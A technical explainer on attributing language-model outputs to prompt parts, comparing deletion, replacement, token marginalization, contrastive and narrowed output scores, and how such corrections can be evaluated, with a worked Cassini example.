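Replacing a word can separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of leaving a gap. But tests have not shown that replacement consistently gives better attributions than deletion, and the results depend heavily on the replacement. Blank tokens can make a prompt less natural than a gap would, and a plausible substitute adds new content.

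### What else deletion changes

Deleting the question from the Cassini prompt removes the request for a date, but it also moves the format line up against the passage. Models use token positions, so this shift alone can change the output. Deleting a single word can also break the grammar, and the prompt may then be unlike natural text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) warns that the model's output for such a prompt may not be accurate. The removal effect would then reflect both the lost information and the unnatural prompt.

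Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altering text makes it abnormal. They computed how unlikely each of 200 film-review sentences was according to the model, and set a cutoff that only 1% of the original sentences exceeded. Then they altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens, starting with those an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many sentences then exceeded the cutoff. The table shows results for a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma 2B, across three attribution methods.

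| What happened to the tokens | Sentences beyond the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Replacement with a mask token | 93–99% |
| Replacement with an unknown-word token | 97–100% |
| Text unchanged, attention to the tokens blocked | 63–81% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1–11% |

Mask tokens made the text abnormal more often than deletion did, even though they keep every other token in its original position. Gemma was trained to predict the next token, not to fill in blanks, so a mask token is not a familiar sign of a missing word. The low figure for rewriting is less surprising, because the cutoff is based on how likely the text is and language models write likely text.

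The choice of operation also affected which attribution method looked best. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests, the three rewriting models produced similar rankings of the methods, but the rankings from deletion, blank tokens and blocked attention did not agree well with those or with each other. These problems almost disappeared in a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, where at most 2.3% of sentences exceeded the cutoff under any operation. The study covers only classification with one small model, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

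The amount of text removed matters too. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of three text classifiers by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points, although part of that loss must come from missing information. ContextCite removes a similar share, but usually in whole sentences, which leaves the grammar of the remaining sentences intact.

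### What to put in the gap

The main alternatives look like this in the Cassini prompt:

| Operation | "When was the Cassini launched?" | "In 1997" in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | "In" |
| Blank tokens | One blank for each original token | "In" and a blank for each token of the year |
| Neutral substitute | "What does the text say?" | "In a certain year" |
| Plausible alternative | "When was Voyager 1 launched?" | "In 2004" |

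Blank tokens let a researcher compare two prompts position by position. In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) use them in a method for reducing social bias in generated reasoning. They replace a four-token sensitive phrase, for example, with four copies of a mask token. They avoid deletion because it alters the syntax, and they avoid swapping one identity for another because that introduces a new attribute. In its evaluation, *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with padding tokens and blurs the selected parts of the image.

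*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also replaces words with a mask token and argues that this avoids unnatural inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's figures are evidence that this does not hold for every model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the text unchanged and stops all positions from attending to the chosen token. This avoids shifting the other tokens or retokenizing the text, but it requires access to the model's internals.

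A neutral substitute keeps the sentence grammatical, but it is hard to say what counts as neutral. For example, "In a certain year" still reveals that the passage gives a year. Replacing the Cassini question with "What does the text say?" doesn't measure the effect of having no question, because the prompt still contains one.

Replacing a word with a plausible alternative avoids the need to find a neutral word, and a model can generate the alternatives. *ReAGent* (2024) takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. With random words, or random words of the same part of speech, the method often took thousands of steps to meet its stopping condition, and its scores were not consistently more faithful.

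### ConceptX

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, compared deletion with two kinds of replacement within their method, ConceptX. It estimates Shapley values for the content words of a prompt and leaves function words such as "the" in place. To make each partial prompt, ConceptX either deletes some of the content words, replaces them with neutral words from GPT-4o mini, or replaces them with antonyms. The model then writes a new response, which ConceptX scores by its similarity in meaning to a target, such as the original response.

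One experiment used 1,113 prompts designed to make a model give harmful responses. Each method picked the most influential word in the prompt. The researchers then deleted that word or replaced it with an antonym and checked how often Mistral 7B still responded unsafely. With the original prompts, it did so 46.3% of the time.

| How the word was chosen | Unsafe after deleting it | Unsafe after replacing it |
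|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| TokenSHAP, which scores all words by deletion | 31.2% | 34.3% |
| ConceptX with neutral substitutes | 28.1% | 30.9% |
| ConceptX with deletion | 24.2% | 30.8% |

The deletion version of ConceptX was about 4 points better than the neutral-substitute version when the final edit was also a deletion, but the two were practically equal when the final edit was a replacement. Some of the deletion version's advantage may therefore come from using the same operation for scoring and testing, though neutral substitutes had no clear advantage in either test.

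Replacing words gave mixed results on film reviews. Amara and colleagues deleted the word each method ranked highest in a review and measured the change in the probability of the predicted sentiment, where a larger change is better. For Gemma 3 4B, the average change was 0.281 when ConceptX ranked words by deletion, 0.252 with neutral replacements and 0.297 with antonyms. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 0.247, 0.253 and 0.232. TokenSHAP did better than all three on Gemma, with 0.333. Amara and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's reliance on words like "not" and "without", which ConceptX doesn't score.

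These experiments test whether the scores identify words worth editing, so they can't show whether replacement moves credit from the question to the evidence. Scoring only content words doesn't exclude structural text. For example, ConceptX could score "Answer" in the format line because it is a noun.

### Choosing replacements by hand

Captum, a software library for attribution, lets the user write a fixed template with slots and choose what fills each slot when its original value is removed. The default is an empty string, which is the same as deletion. In Captum's example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and asks the model to continue a list of his personal interests. Deleting "Dave" leaves the first sentence without a subject, so the user can replace "Dave" with "Sarah" and "Palm Coast" with "Seattle".

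The scores are then relative to the chosen replacements. Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. Another city could give a different result, so Captum can draw replacements from a list and average the scores over several trials.

Some slots have to change together. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" but keeping "Florida" would put Seattle in the wrong state, so the example groups the city with the state, and the name with the pronoun. "Cassini" also has to change in both the passage and the question, because if "Voyager 1" replaces it only in the passage, the passage no longer answers the question. But changing both gives a single score that can't be divided between the question and the evidence.

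### Averaging over every possible token

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. Its score for the token $x_i$ compares the probability of the response under the full prompt with its probability when the value of that token is unknown:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{-i})}$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ still there but its token unspecified. This is the strict reading of Sengupta and colleagues' formula, applied to one token and one response. To compute the denominator, one puts each token $w$ of the vocabulary $V$ into the position, computes the probability of the original response, and takes a weighted average:

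$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w \in V} p(y \mid x_{i \to w})\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

The weight $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt, including the text after the gap. A language model doesn't output this directly, because it predicts each token only from the text before it. Bayes' rule gives the weight from probabilities that the model does output:

$$p(w \mid x_{-i}) = \frac{p(w \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, w)}{\sum_{w' \in V} p(w' \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, w')}$$

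The numerator is the probability of $w$ given the earlier text, times the probability of the later text once $w$ is in place. The denominator makes the weights add up to one. For example, "banana" might be grammatical after "When was the", but it gets little weight if the rest of the prompt is about a space probe.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) used the same kind of average for text classifiers. It took the weights for the average from BERT, another model trained to fill in missing words, whereas the newer method takes them from the model it explains.

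### Why predictable words lose credit

The original token is one of the tokens in the average. The average is therefore at least $p(x_i \mid x_{-i})\,p(y \mid x)$, which puts an upper limit on the score:

$$A_i \le -\log p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$$

Suppose "Answer" in the format line of the Cassini prompt has a probability of 0.9 given the rest of the prompt. Its score can't exceed 0.11 nats, even if deleting it would make the response thousands of times less likely. A year with a probability of 0.01 could score up to 4.6 nats. Averaging should therefore lower the scores of standard template words without anyone having to mark them as structural.

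The same limit applies to evidence and to the question's words. If the passage states the year twice, each copy makes the other predictable, so both may score close to zero, just as they do under leave-one-out. If the passage mentions only Cassini, the name in the question is easy to guess. If it mentions both Cassini and Voyager 1, and either is equally likely in the question, the name can score at most 0.7 nats.

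Pham and colleagues consider this limitation a basic flaw of input marginalization. In their example, a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and one of the sentences mentions "hot air balloons". BERT can guess "hot" with near certainty from the surrounding words, so the word scores close to zero. The score stayed close to zero even after the researchers randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer, so it reflected BERT's predictions more than the classifier's behaviour.

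One study found no evidence that averaging over replacements was better than leave-one-out for single words. On film reviews, averaging did better when the test replaced the top-ranked words and worse when the test deleted them. To avoid favoring either method, another test removed the top-ranked words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Leave-one-out was significantly better in one of six comparisons, with no significant difference in the other five.

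Replacement helped more when many words were missing. LIME, which fits a linear model to random removals much as ContextCite does, found slightly more useful words when BERT filled the gaps, but its scores did not agree any better with the words people had marked as important. The models tested were BERT classifiers from 2021, and none of these studies repeated the comparison on long prompts for a current chat model.

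### What the probabilistic score found

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* tested its score on 7 prompts and 8 models with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt contained the Cassini passage and question, labeled "Passage" and "Question", but no "Answer:" line. Despite the averaging, "Question" scored high in this prompt, and both "Sentence" and "Question" scored high in another.

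The upper limit helps explain this. A token can score 3 nats only if the model gives it a probability of 5% or less based on the rest of the prompt. So the labels that scored high must have been hard for these small models to predict, even though they look routine to a person. A larger model, or a prompt with several solved examples in the same format, might make the labels more predictable and lower their scores.

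Labels scored lower when the tokenizer split them. In the Cassini prompt, the models shown split "Passage" into two pieces, and it scored lower than "Question", which stayed whole. In the other prompt, "Sentence" scored lower for GPT-Neo, which split it, than for models that kept it whole. A likely reason is that each piece makes the other easier to guess. If so, a label can lose credit because of how the tokenizer divides it, even when it affects the response just as much.

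A score can also be negative, which means the response is more likely on average with other tokens in that position. This happened with "age", the second piece of "Passage", in Llama 3.2 1B. The model had responded to the Cassini question with "1997?", followed by an "Answer" label, the year again and a comment on the sentence's grammar. The calculation favoured "entence" as a replacement, so the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence". The new response began "The answer is 1997" and was more coherent, but it still discussed grammar afterwards.

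Changing the label improved the form of the answer but left the year the same. The paper suggests that the model had rarely seen "Passage" paired with "Question" in training. But replacing only "age", which produced the nonsense word "Passentence", gave the same improved response. This makes it less clear that a familiar label caused the improvement, and one prompt on one small model isn't enough to tell.

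The averaging also takes far more computation than deletion. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring every token of a 40-token prompt requires about 4 million replacements, compared with 41 runs for leave-one-out. The paper proposes using only the most probable replacements in future work. Pham and colleagues did this with BERT's ten most likely words, which covered 81–92% of the probability on average, and reached the same conclusions as with a longer list.

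Even that would not make averaging over whole questions practical. There are $10^{30}$ possible sequences of six tokens from the same vocabulary, and most are not questions. A researcher can instead substitute a few other questions and see what happens to the original response.

### Swapping the question

Let $Q$ be the original question and $Q'$ another question of the same form, with the passage and format line fixed. The removal effect of $Q$ can be split in two by adding and subtracting the log-probability of the original response under $Q'$:

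$$\begin{aligned}
\log p(y \mid Q) - \log p(y \mid \text{no question}) ={}& \underbrace{\log p(y \mid Q') - \log p(y \mid \text{no question})}_{\text{having some question}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\log p(y \mid Q) - \log p(y \mid Q')}_{\text{having this question}}
\end{aligned}$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any $Q'$. In the worked example, the response "Cassini was launched in 1997." had a log-probability of −1 with the original question and −15 without it, a removal effect of 14 nats. The table below adds invented values for three replacements.

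| Replacement question | log p(y) | Effect of having some question | Effect of having this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In what year did Cassini launch?" | −1.5 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| "Where was the Cassini going?" | −9 | 6 | 8 |
| "When was Voyager 1 launched?" | −18 | −3 | 17 |

Each row adds up to 14, but the split depends heavily on the replacement. The effect of having some question is negative for Voyager 1 because a question about Voyager 1 makes the original response less likely than no question does. With no question, the model may restate the passage, whereas the Voyager 1 question directs it to a different spacecraft.

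The split between structural and informational effects therefore depends on which replacement is used. It still shows how much the original response depends on asking $Q$ instead of a particular alternative. That comparison avoids the unnatural prompt with no question, which enters only the other term. Averaging both effects over several replacements keeps their sum at 14, and the spread between replacements shows how much the choice of replacement matters.

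It helps to choose replacement questions that the passage can answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) built a collection of tasks in which each text could answer any question from the same task. They then swapped questions inside the model by taking its internal state at the end of one prompt, partway through the network, and inserting it at the same point while the model processed another prompt. If the first prompt asked for the city and the second told a story about Bob in Paris, the model answered "Paris", whatever the second prompt asked.

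The experiments covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept more than 70% of its normal probability after the swap. This supports treating the choice of question as something that can change while the evidence stays fixed. The method doesn't provide an attribution score, and it requires access to the model's internals.

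In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) randomly reassigned questions across whole datasets, kept each passage with its original answer, and trained models on the result. On a set of news articles, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3%. On SQuAD, where the answer is a span of the passage, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer fell from 79.1 to 14.8. But accuracy stayed above 80% on four of twenty sets of artificial stories, so in those sets the passage alone was usually enough to find the answer.

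Those results describe how much the datasets require the question, because the models could learn to do without it. They don't show how a model trained on normal prompts would respond to a swap.

A swap also changes the wording, which can affect the output by itself. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* using 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they applied the same check to an earlier study of patient gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of a paraphrase. They did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the check can detect real effects.

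The Cassini table already includes such a check in its first row. Rephrasing the question causes a drop of 0.5 nats, while asking about the destination causes a drop of 8, so most of the larger drop comes from asking for something else. A fair comparison needs several paraphrases that change about as many tokens as the swap does. Yang and colleagues match the share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point where they can, and compare the two effects prompt by prompt.

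## Can the output score cancel general disruption?

A narrower output score can cancel much of the credit that the question gets for disruption, but it can also cancel credit that the evidence should get. The log-probability of a whole response covers its wording, format and facts, so a unit that affects every word, as the question does, gets credit for all three. Changing the output score changes the amount of this credit, whereas restricting the eligible units only hides it.

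Scoring the whole response is still common. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the response's summed log-probability and excludes punctuation and formatting markers from the attribution to reduce noise. This removes some structural tokens from the ranking, but "Cassini" and "launched" in the response still add to the question's score.

### Scoring only the answer tokens

The simplest alternative is to keep only the terms of the sum that belong to the answer. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions that hold "1997", the score is

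$$F(x; y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

DeltaTrace uses this formula and lets the user choose the positions. To test whether it finds the right evidence, Liang and colleagues score only the answer tokens on tasks where the model follows a chain of variable assignments, and the full response, including the reasoning, on their other retrieval tasks.

In the earlier worked example, scoring only the year cut the question's effect from 14 nats to 0.4 and left the passage's at 3. Abbas and colleagues found some experimental support for narrowing the score. They could better tell whether a claim came from the passages when they scored only the disputed value.

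But the question's 0.4 nats understates its role, because the words before the year restate the question and still supply its information when it is removed. The question would score higher if the response gave the same fact as just "1997". Nguyen notes that scores computed this way add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier words, not to everything that produced the token.

Earlier words in the response can also supply the answer when the evidence is removed. Suppose the model writes "The passage gives the launch year as 1997. The answer is 1997." The model can copy the second "1997" from the first, so if the researcher scores only the second, removing the passage may have almost no effect. Scoring the first mention of the year avoids this, but only when the response states the fact before using it. If the model calculates its answer over several steps, there may be no earlier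 mention to score.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, show how much this matters for school maths problems. They inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of each problem, had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters solve it step by step, and then explained the final sentence of the solution. They counted every original sentence of the problem as needed, normally including the question. Their coverage measure is the fraction of needed sentences whose share of the credit is within 50% of an equal share.

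Replacing one prompt sentence at a time while keeping the earlier reasoning fixed gave an average coverage of only 0.19–0.26. In one example, the scores missed two sentences with facts that the calculation required. A sentence also counts as missed if it gets too much credit, so low coverage doesn't always mean that the method gave sentences too little credit.

Walker and Ewetz address this by also scoring the earlier generated sentences and passing their credit back to the prompt. For each generated sentence, they measure the effect of every earlier sentence, set negative effects to zero and scale the rest to add up to one. They then multiply these shares along every path from the answer to the prompt and add up the results. This raised coverage to 0.42–0.44 for the same removal method. With Integrated Gradients, the gains were smaller, and coverage fell slightly for two of the four models.

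Following these paths also gives credit back to the question. Suppose the year in the Cassini response gets 60% of its credit from the passage and 40% from "Cassini was launched in", and those words get 75% of theirs from the question and 25% from the passage. Passing the credit back gives the passage 70% (60% plus a quarter of 40%) and the question 30%. This helps someone who wants to know how the model arrived at the answer, but for someone checking sources, the question is again taking some of the credit. The scaling also removes the absolute size of each effect, so weak evidence can have a large share.

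### Comparing the answer with an alternative

A contrastive score measures how much higher a model scores its actual answer than a named alternative, called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) developed such explanations for text classifiers by projecting the model's internal representation of the input to keep only the features that separate two possible labels. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended the approach to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

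One of their three methods removes parts of the input. Written with log-probabilities, the score of unit $i$ for an answer $y$ and a foil $y'$ is

$$s_i(y, y') = \left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})\right] - \left[\log p(y' \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x_{\setminus i})\right]$$

The score is the unit's removal effect on the answer minus its removal effect on the foil. If removing the unit makes the answer and the foil each ten times less likely, both effects are 2.3 nats and the score is zero.

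Yin and Neubig's main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model chose this one. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" gets credit for favouring "barking", while "stop" gets credit when the foil is "walking". Like the format line of the Cassini prompt, "from" determines what kind of word comes next.

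Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where grammar decides which version is right. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence and two models, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The gain tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is encouraging for finding evidence in a distant passage, although the tests used only single sentences.

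The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary removal scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. They rated 46.5% of the ordinary removal explanations and 64.9% of the contrastive ones as useful, so perceived usefulness rose far more than accuracy.

The Cassini prompt shows how the subtraction affects structural credit. This time the response is just "1997", so it has no earlier words that could substitute for the question. The foil is "1998", and the log-probabilities are invented.

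| Prompt | log p("1997") | log p("1998") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.1 | −6.1 | 6 |
| Without the passage | −3.1 | −4.1 | 1 |
| Without the question | −9.1 | −14.1 | 5 |
| Without the format line | −5.1 | −11.1 | 6 |

Scoring the answer alone gives the question 9 nats, the format line 5 and the passage 3. The contrastive scores are 5 for the passage, 1 for the question and 0 for the format line, so the passage moves from last place to first. Removing the format line lowers both "1997" and "1998" by 5 nats, so the drops cancel. Removing the question lowers "1997" by 9 and "1998" by 8, leaving a difference of 1. Removing the passage lowers "1997" by 3 and raises "1998" by 2, for a difference of 5.

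The passage's lead depends on the foil. Suppose the foil is instead "Saturn", which is also in the passage but answers a different question. Its log-probability is −9.1 with the complete prompt, −10.1 without the passage, −8.1 without the question and −12.1 without the format line.

| Foil | Passage | Question | Format line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer alone) | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| "1998" | 5 | 1 | 0 |
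| "Saturn" | 2 | 10 | 2 |

With "Saturn", the question gets even more credit than it did without a foil, because the question makes a year more suitable than a planet. A foil can isolate the evidence only if it fits the same question and format, and even then it doesn't always. If the passage gives 1977 for Voyager 1 and 1997 for Cassini, the foil "1977" has the right format, but the question again determines which year is correct.

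ContextCite converts the original response's probability $p$ to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which also compares that response with alternatives, but with all other possible responses combined. When general disruption makes the original response less likely, the others become more likely in total, so the disruption doesn't cancel.

### Contrastive scores on real errors

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains models' mistakes on benchmarks by finding the first wrong token in a response and working out why the model preferred it to a correct one. It does this by passing the difference between the two tokens' scores backwards through the network, using a method called AttnLRP, rather than by removing parts of the prompt.

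In one case, a user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With " and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma. It has little influence in this model, but it clearly counts against the comma in the larger Qwen3-4B. The score can therefore give credit to structural text when that text affects the choice between the two options, which is what someone debugging the prompt would want.

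Suitable foils were hard to find. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if replacing the wrong token with it led to a correct continuation, and also required a clear preference for the wrong token. Across four benchmarks, only 17% to 41% of failures yielded a usable pair. On three of the benchmarks, failures were excluded mainly because they had no valid foil.

The choice among reasonable foils mattered less. The researchers tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This small test supports using any of several plausible foils, but it didn't include a change as large as the one from "1998" to "Saturn".

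A contrastive score doesn't guarantee that evidence will get most of the credit, either. Mohammadi's experiment with two flights used a contrastive score, and the prices and travel times still got less than half of the credit. In Tan and colleagues' study, special tokens, such as the one that begins the text, often had very large scores even after the subtraction, and the researchers left them out when scaling the results.

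Some errors have no clear source in the prompt. In one maths problem, Qwen3-0.6B wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, then chose "0" as the next digit instead of the correct "1". Contrasting the two digits isolates that choice, but neither the input scores nor a coarse map of the model's internal states explained it. The error probably came from how the model carried out the calculation.

### Logit, log-probability or probability?

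Even for a single token, there is more than one score to explain. The model first gives each token $w$ in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, $\ell_w$. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so the log-probability of the answer token $y$ is

$$\log p(y) = \ell_y - \log \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$$

Unlike the answer's logit, its log-probability also depends on the logits of all competing tokens. If removing a unit raised every logit by 2, the answer's logit would rise by 2, but its log-probability wouldn't change.

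Nguyen compared the three scores on the same 120 factual questions used to measure the template's share of the credit, and again used Integrated Gradients. Each score produced a different ranking of the prompt tokens.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

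The lowest correlation is between log-probability and probability, although one is the logarithm of the other. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so points on the integration path where the answer is unlikely count for much less when the score is the probability.

This disagreement can't occur with leave-one-out, because every unit's score is measured from the same full-prompt value. The unit whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first on either scale. Methods that average over many partial prompts, such as the Shapley value, can still rank units differently on the two scales.

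The shares do change under leave-one-out. In the example where the response is just "1997", the probability is about 0.905 with the complete prompt, 0.045 without the passage, 0.006 without the format line and 0.0001 without the question.

| Unit removed | Fall in log-probability | Share | Fall in probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 9 | 53% | 0.905 | 34% |
| Format line | 5 | 29% | 0.899 | 34% |
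| Passage | 3 | 18% | 0.860 | 32% |

Using probabilities makes the question's lead almost disappear, but only because a probability can't fall below zero. Once a removal has made the answer unlikely, further disruption can barely lower its probability. The three units look equally important, and the score still doesn't show which one supplied the year.

A contrastive score gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities, because the sum over the vocabulary is the same for the answer and the foil and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. General disruption also cancels in a difference of log-probabilities, but not in a difference of plain probabilities. If a removal cuts the answer from 0.6 to 0.06 and the foil from 0.06 to 0.006, the log difference stays at 2.3, while the probability difference drops from 0.54 to 0.054.

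### Comparing one sentence with the others

A longer response offers another comparison that doesn't require a foil. Yan and colleagues define sentence specificity as the fall in one sentence's log-probability minus the average fall in the other sentences. With $K$ sentences, and $D_k(i)$ for the fall per token in sentence $k$ when unit $i$ is hidden, it is

$$\text{specificity}_k(i) = D_k(i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne k} D_j(i)$$

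Suppose a response is "Cassini was launched in 1997. It travelled to Saturn. NASA led the mission." The source is a file that begins "The probe in this file is Cassini" and later contains "It lifted off in 1997". The table gives invented falls in nats per token.

| Unit removed | Launch sentence | Saturn sentence | NASA sentence | Specificity for the launch sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It lifted off in 1997" | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
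| The question | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "The probe in this file is Cassini" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the question does the most damage, but the question scores zero on specificity because removing it harms all three sentences equally. The line that identifies the probe also scores zero, although it is evidence that every sentence depends on, so specificity can't distinguish it from the question.

A unit's specificity scores across all sentences add up to zero. They show where its effect is concentrated, but not how large it is overall. A source with a score of zero for every sentence could be irrelevant or essential to all of them.

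The question's effect is also unlikely to be this even. The opening sentence restates much of the question, so under fixed-response scoring, removing the question should affect that sentence most. If the falls were 4, 1 and 1, the question would have a specificity of 3 for the opening sentence and −1.5 for each of the others. It would then outrank the sentence that contains the date.

Yan and colleagues use specificity to check that the sources they select for a sentence matter more to it than to the rest of the response. They never hide the question or the template, so their experiments don't show how evenly the damage from doing so would spread across the response.

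The measure is undefined for a response with one sentence, such as "Cassini was launched in 1997." A researcher could instead apply the same subtraction to words, taking the fall in the year's log-probability minus the average fall for the other tokens. In the original worked example, removing the question lowered the log-probability of the year by 0.4 nats and that of the rest of the sentence by 13.6. If the rest has five tokens, the question's score is 0.4 − 2.7, or about −2.3. The format line scores about −1.5 and the passage scores 3. The passage ranks first, but only because it affects one word and the question affects the others.

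### What each score hides

An instruction that controls the whole response can receive little attribution under all three narrower scores. Suppose the prompt includes "Answer in French" and the model replies with several French sentences about Cassini. Removing the instruction would make nearly all of the wording less likely. But it would have little effect on the year given the French words before it, and it would affect "1997" and "1998" about equally. Once the first sentence has established the language, removing the instruction may also affect the later sentences about equally.

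That result is right for a source checker, but a developer who wants to know why the reply is in French needs a different score. The log-probability of the whole response would show the instruction's effect, and so would a contrastive score that compares the first word with the English word the model might have used instead.

Contrastive scores can also miss evidence that narrows down the answer. A passage that gives Cassini's launch date only as "in 1997 or 1998" may make both years hundreds of times more likely than any other. If it favours them equally, it scores zero when one is the answer and the other is the foil, but it would score high with "2004" as the foil. Using several foils or reporting the effect on the answer alone would reveal this kind of contribution.

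The effect on the correct answer alone also shows how much disruption the subtraction has removed. In the example with "1997" and "1998", the format line has a contrastive score of zero, but removing it makes the correct answer about 150 times less likely.

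## How can a correction be tested?

The usual test of an attribution method can't show whether a correction for structural dominance works, because it measures removal effects too. Evaluators remove the units that the method ranks highest and recompute the probability of the original response. The more the probability falls, the better the method scores. Removing the question usually causes the largest fall, so a ranking can score well by putting the question first, even if it orders the evidence badly.

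In the worked Cassini example, removing the question lowered the log-probability of the response by 14 nats, removing the format line by 8 and removing the passage by 3. Four possible rankings would get these results:

| Ranking | Fall after removing the first unit | Fall after removing the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Question, format line, passage | 14 | 23 |
| Question, passage, format line | 14 | 27 |
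| Passage, question, format line | 3 | 27 |
| Passage, format line, question | 3 | 11 |

Someone checking sources wants the passage ranked first, but rankings that put it there score only 3 for the first removal. Moving the question down the ranking worsens the score, so a successful correction looks like a failure.

Reversing the test by keeping only the top-ranked unit and removing everything else doesn't help. The question still scores highest because it has by far the largest effect on its own.

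### A removal test is also an attribution method

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. A test that deletes one token and measures the fall in the model's score is the same calculation as leave-one-out, so grading other methods with it measures how closely they agree with leave-one-out.

They showed that the best-scoring method can depend on the choice of test. Using a film-review classifier, they compared leave-one-out, input marginalization (which averages over likely replacements) and HEDGE, which scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with padding. Higher is better in each row.

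| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top-ranked words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces low-ranked words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method came first on the test that most resembled it, although input marginalization led by only 0.013. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly found that, for images, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods depended heavily on whether the test replaced deleted pixels with noise, a single value or something else.

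Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern with three newer language models on three datasets. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, caused the largest fall with a single removal in six of the nine combinations. ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, best predicted the effects of random removals in all nine. When they instead measured whether the model still answered correctly, a third method, TracLLM, did best in seven of nine settings. That test used different questions, so the new measure may not be the only reason a different method did best.

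### Testing only the evidence

To keep the question from ranking first, Nguyen proposes that the test remove only eligible units, leave everything else in place and use the same output score that the method explains. For a prompt with ten passages, one would drop the question and format line from every ranking and then compare the order of the passages.

Under this rule, restricting the eligible units can't show any improvement, because it doesn't change how leave-one-out ranks the passages. The restriction is a choice about what to explain, and no removal test can validate that choice. Replacing words, narrowing the output score and removing units jointly can all change the ranking, so a test can compare those corrections.

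Mixing structure and evidence can also distort comparisons between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared removal effects across eleven models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing segments of both the system prompt and the user's message. For the median pair of models, one model's effects explained 45% of the variation in the other's. Two models that both depend on the question will agree to some extent for that reason alone, so comparing how they use evidence requires analyzing the passage sentences separately.

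Removing almost any text makes the response somewhat less likely, so a test also needs a comparison with random units. These should match the selected units in number and, if the units vary widely in length, in total size. Nguyen used five random orders for each ranking of tokens. The attribution ranking had a success rate of 91% when tokens were removed, but 78% when the test started with the tokens hidden and restored the highest-ranked first.

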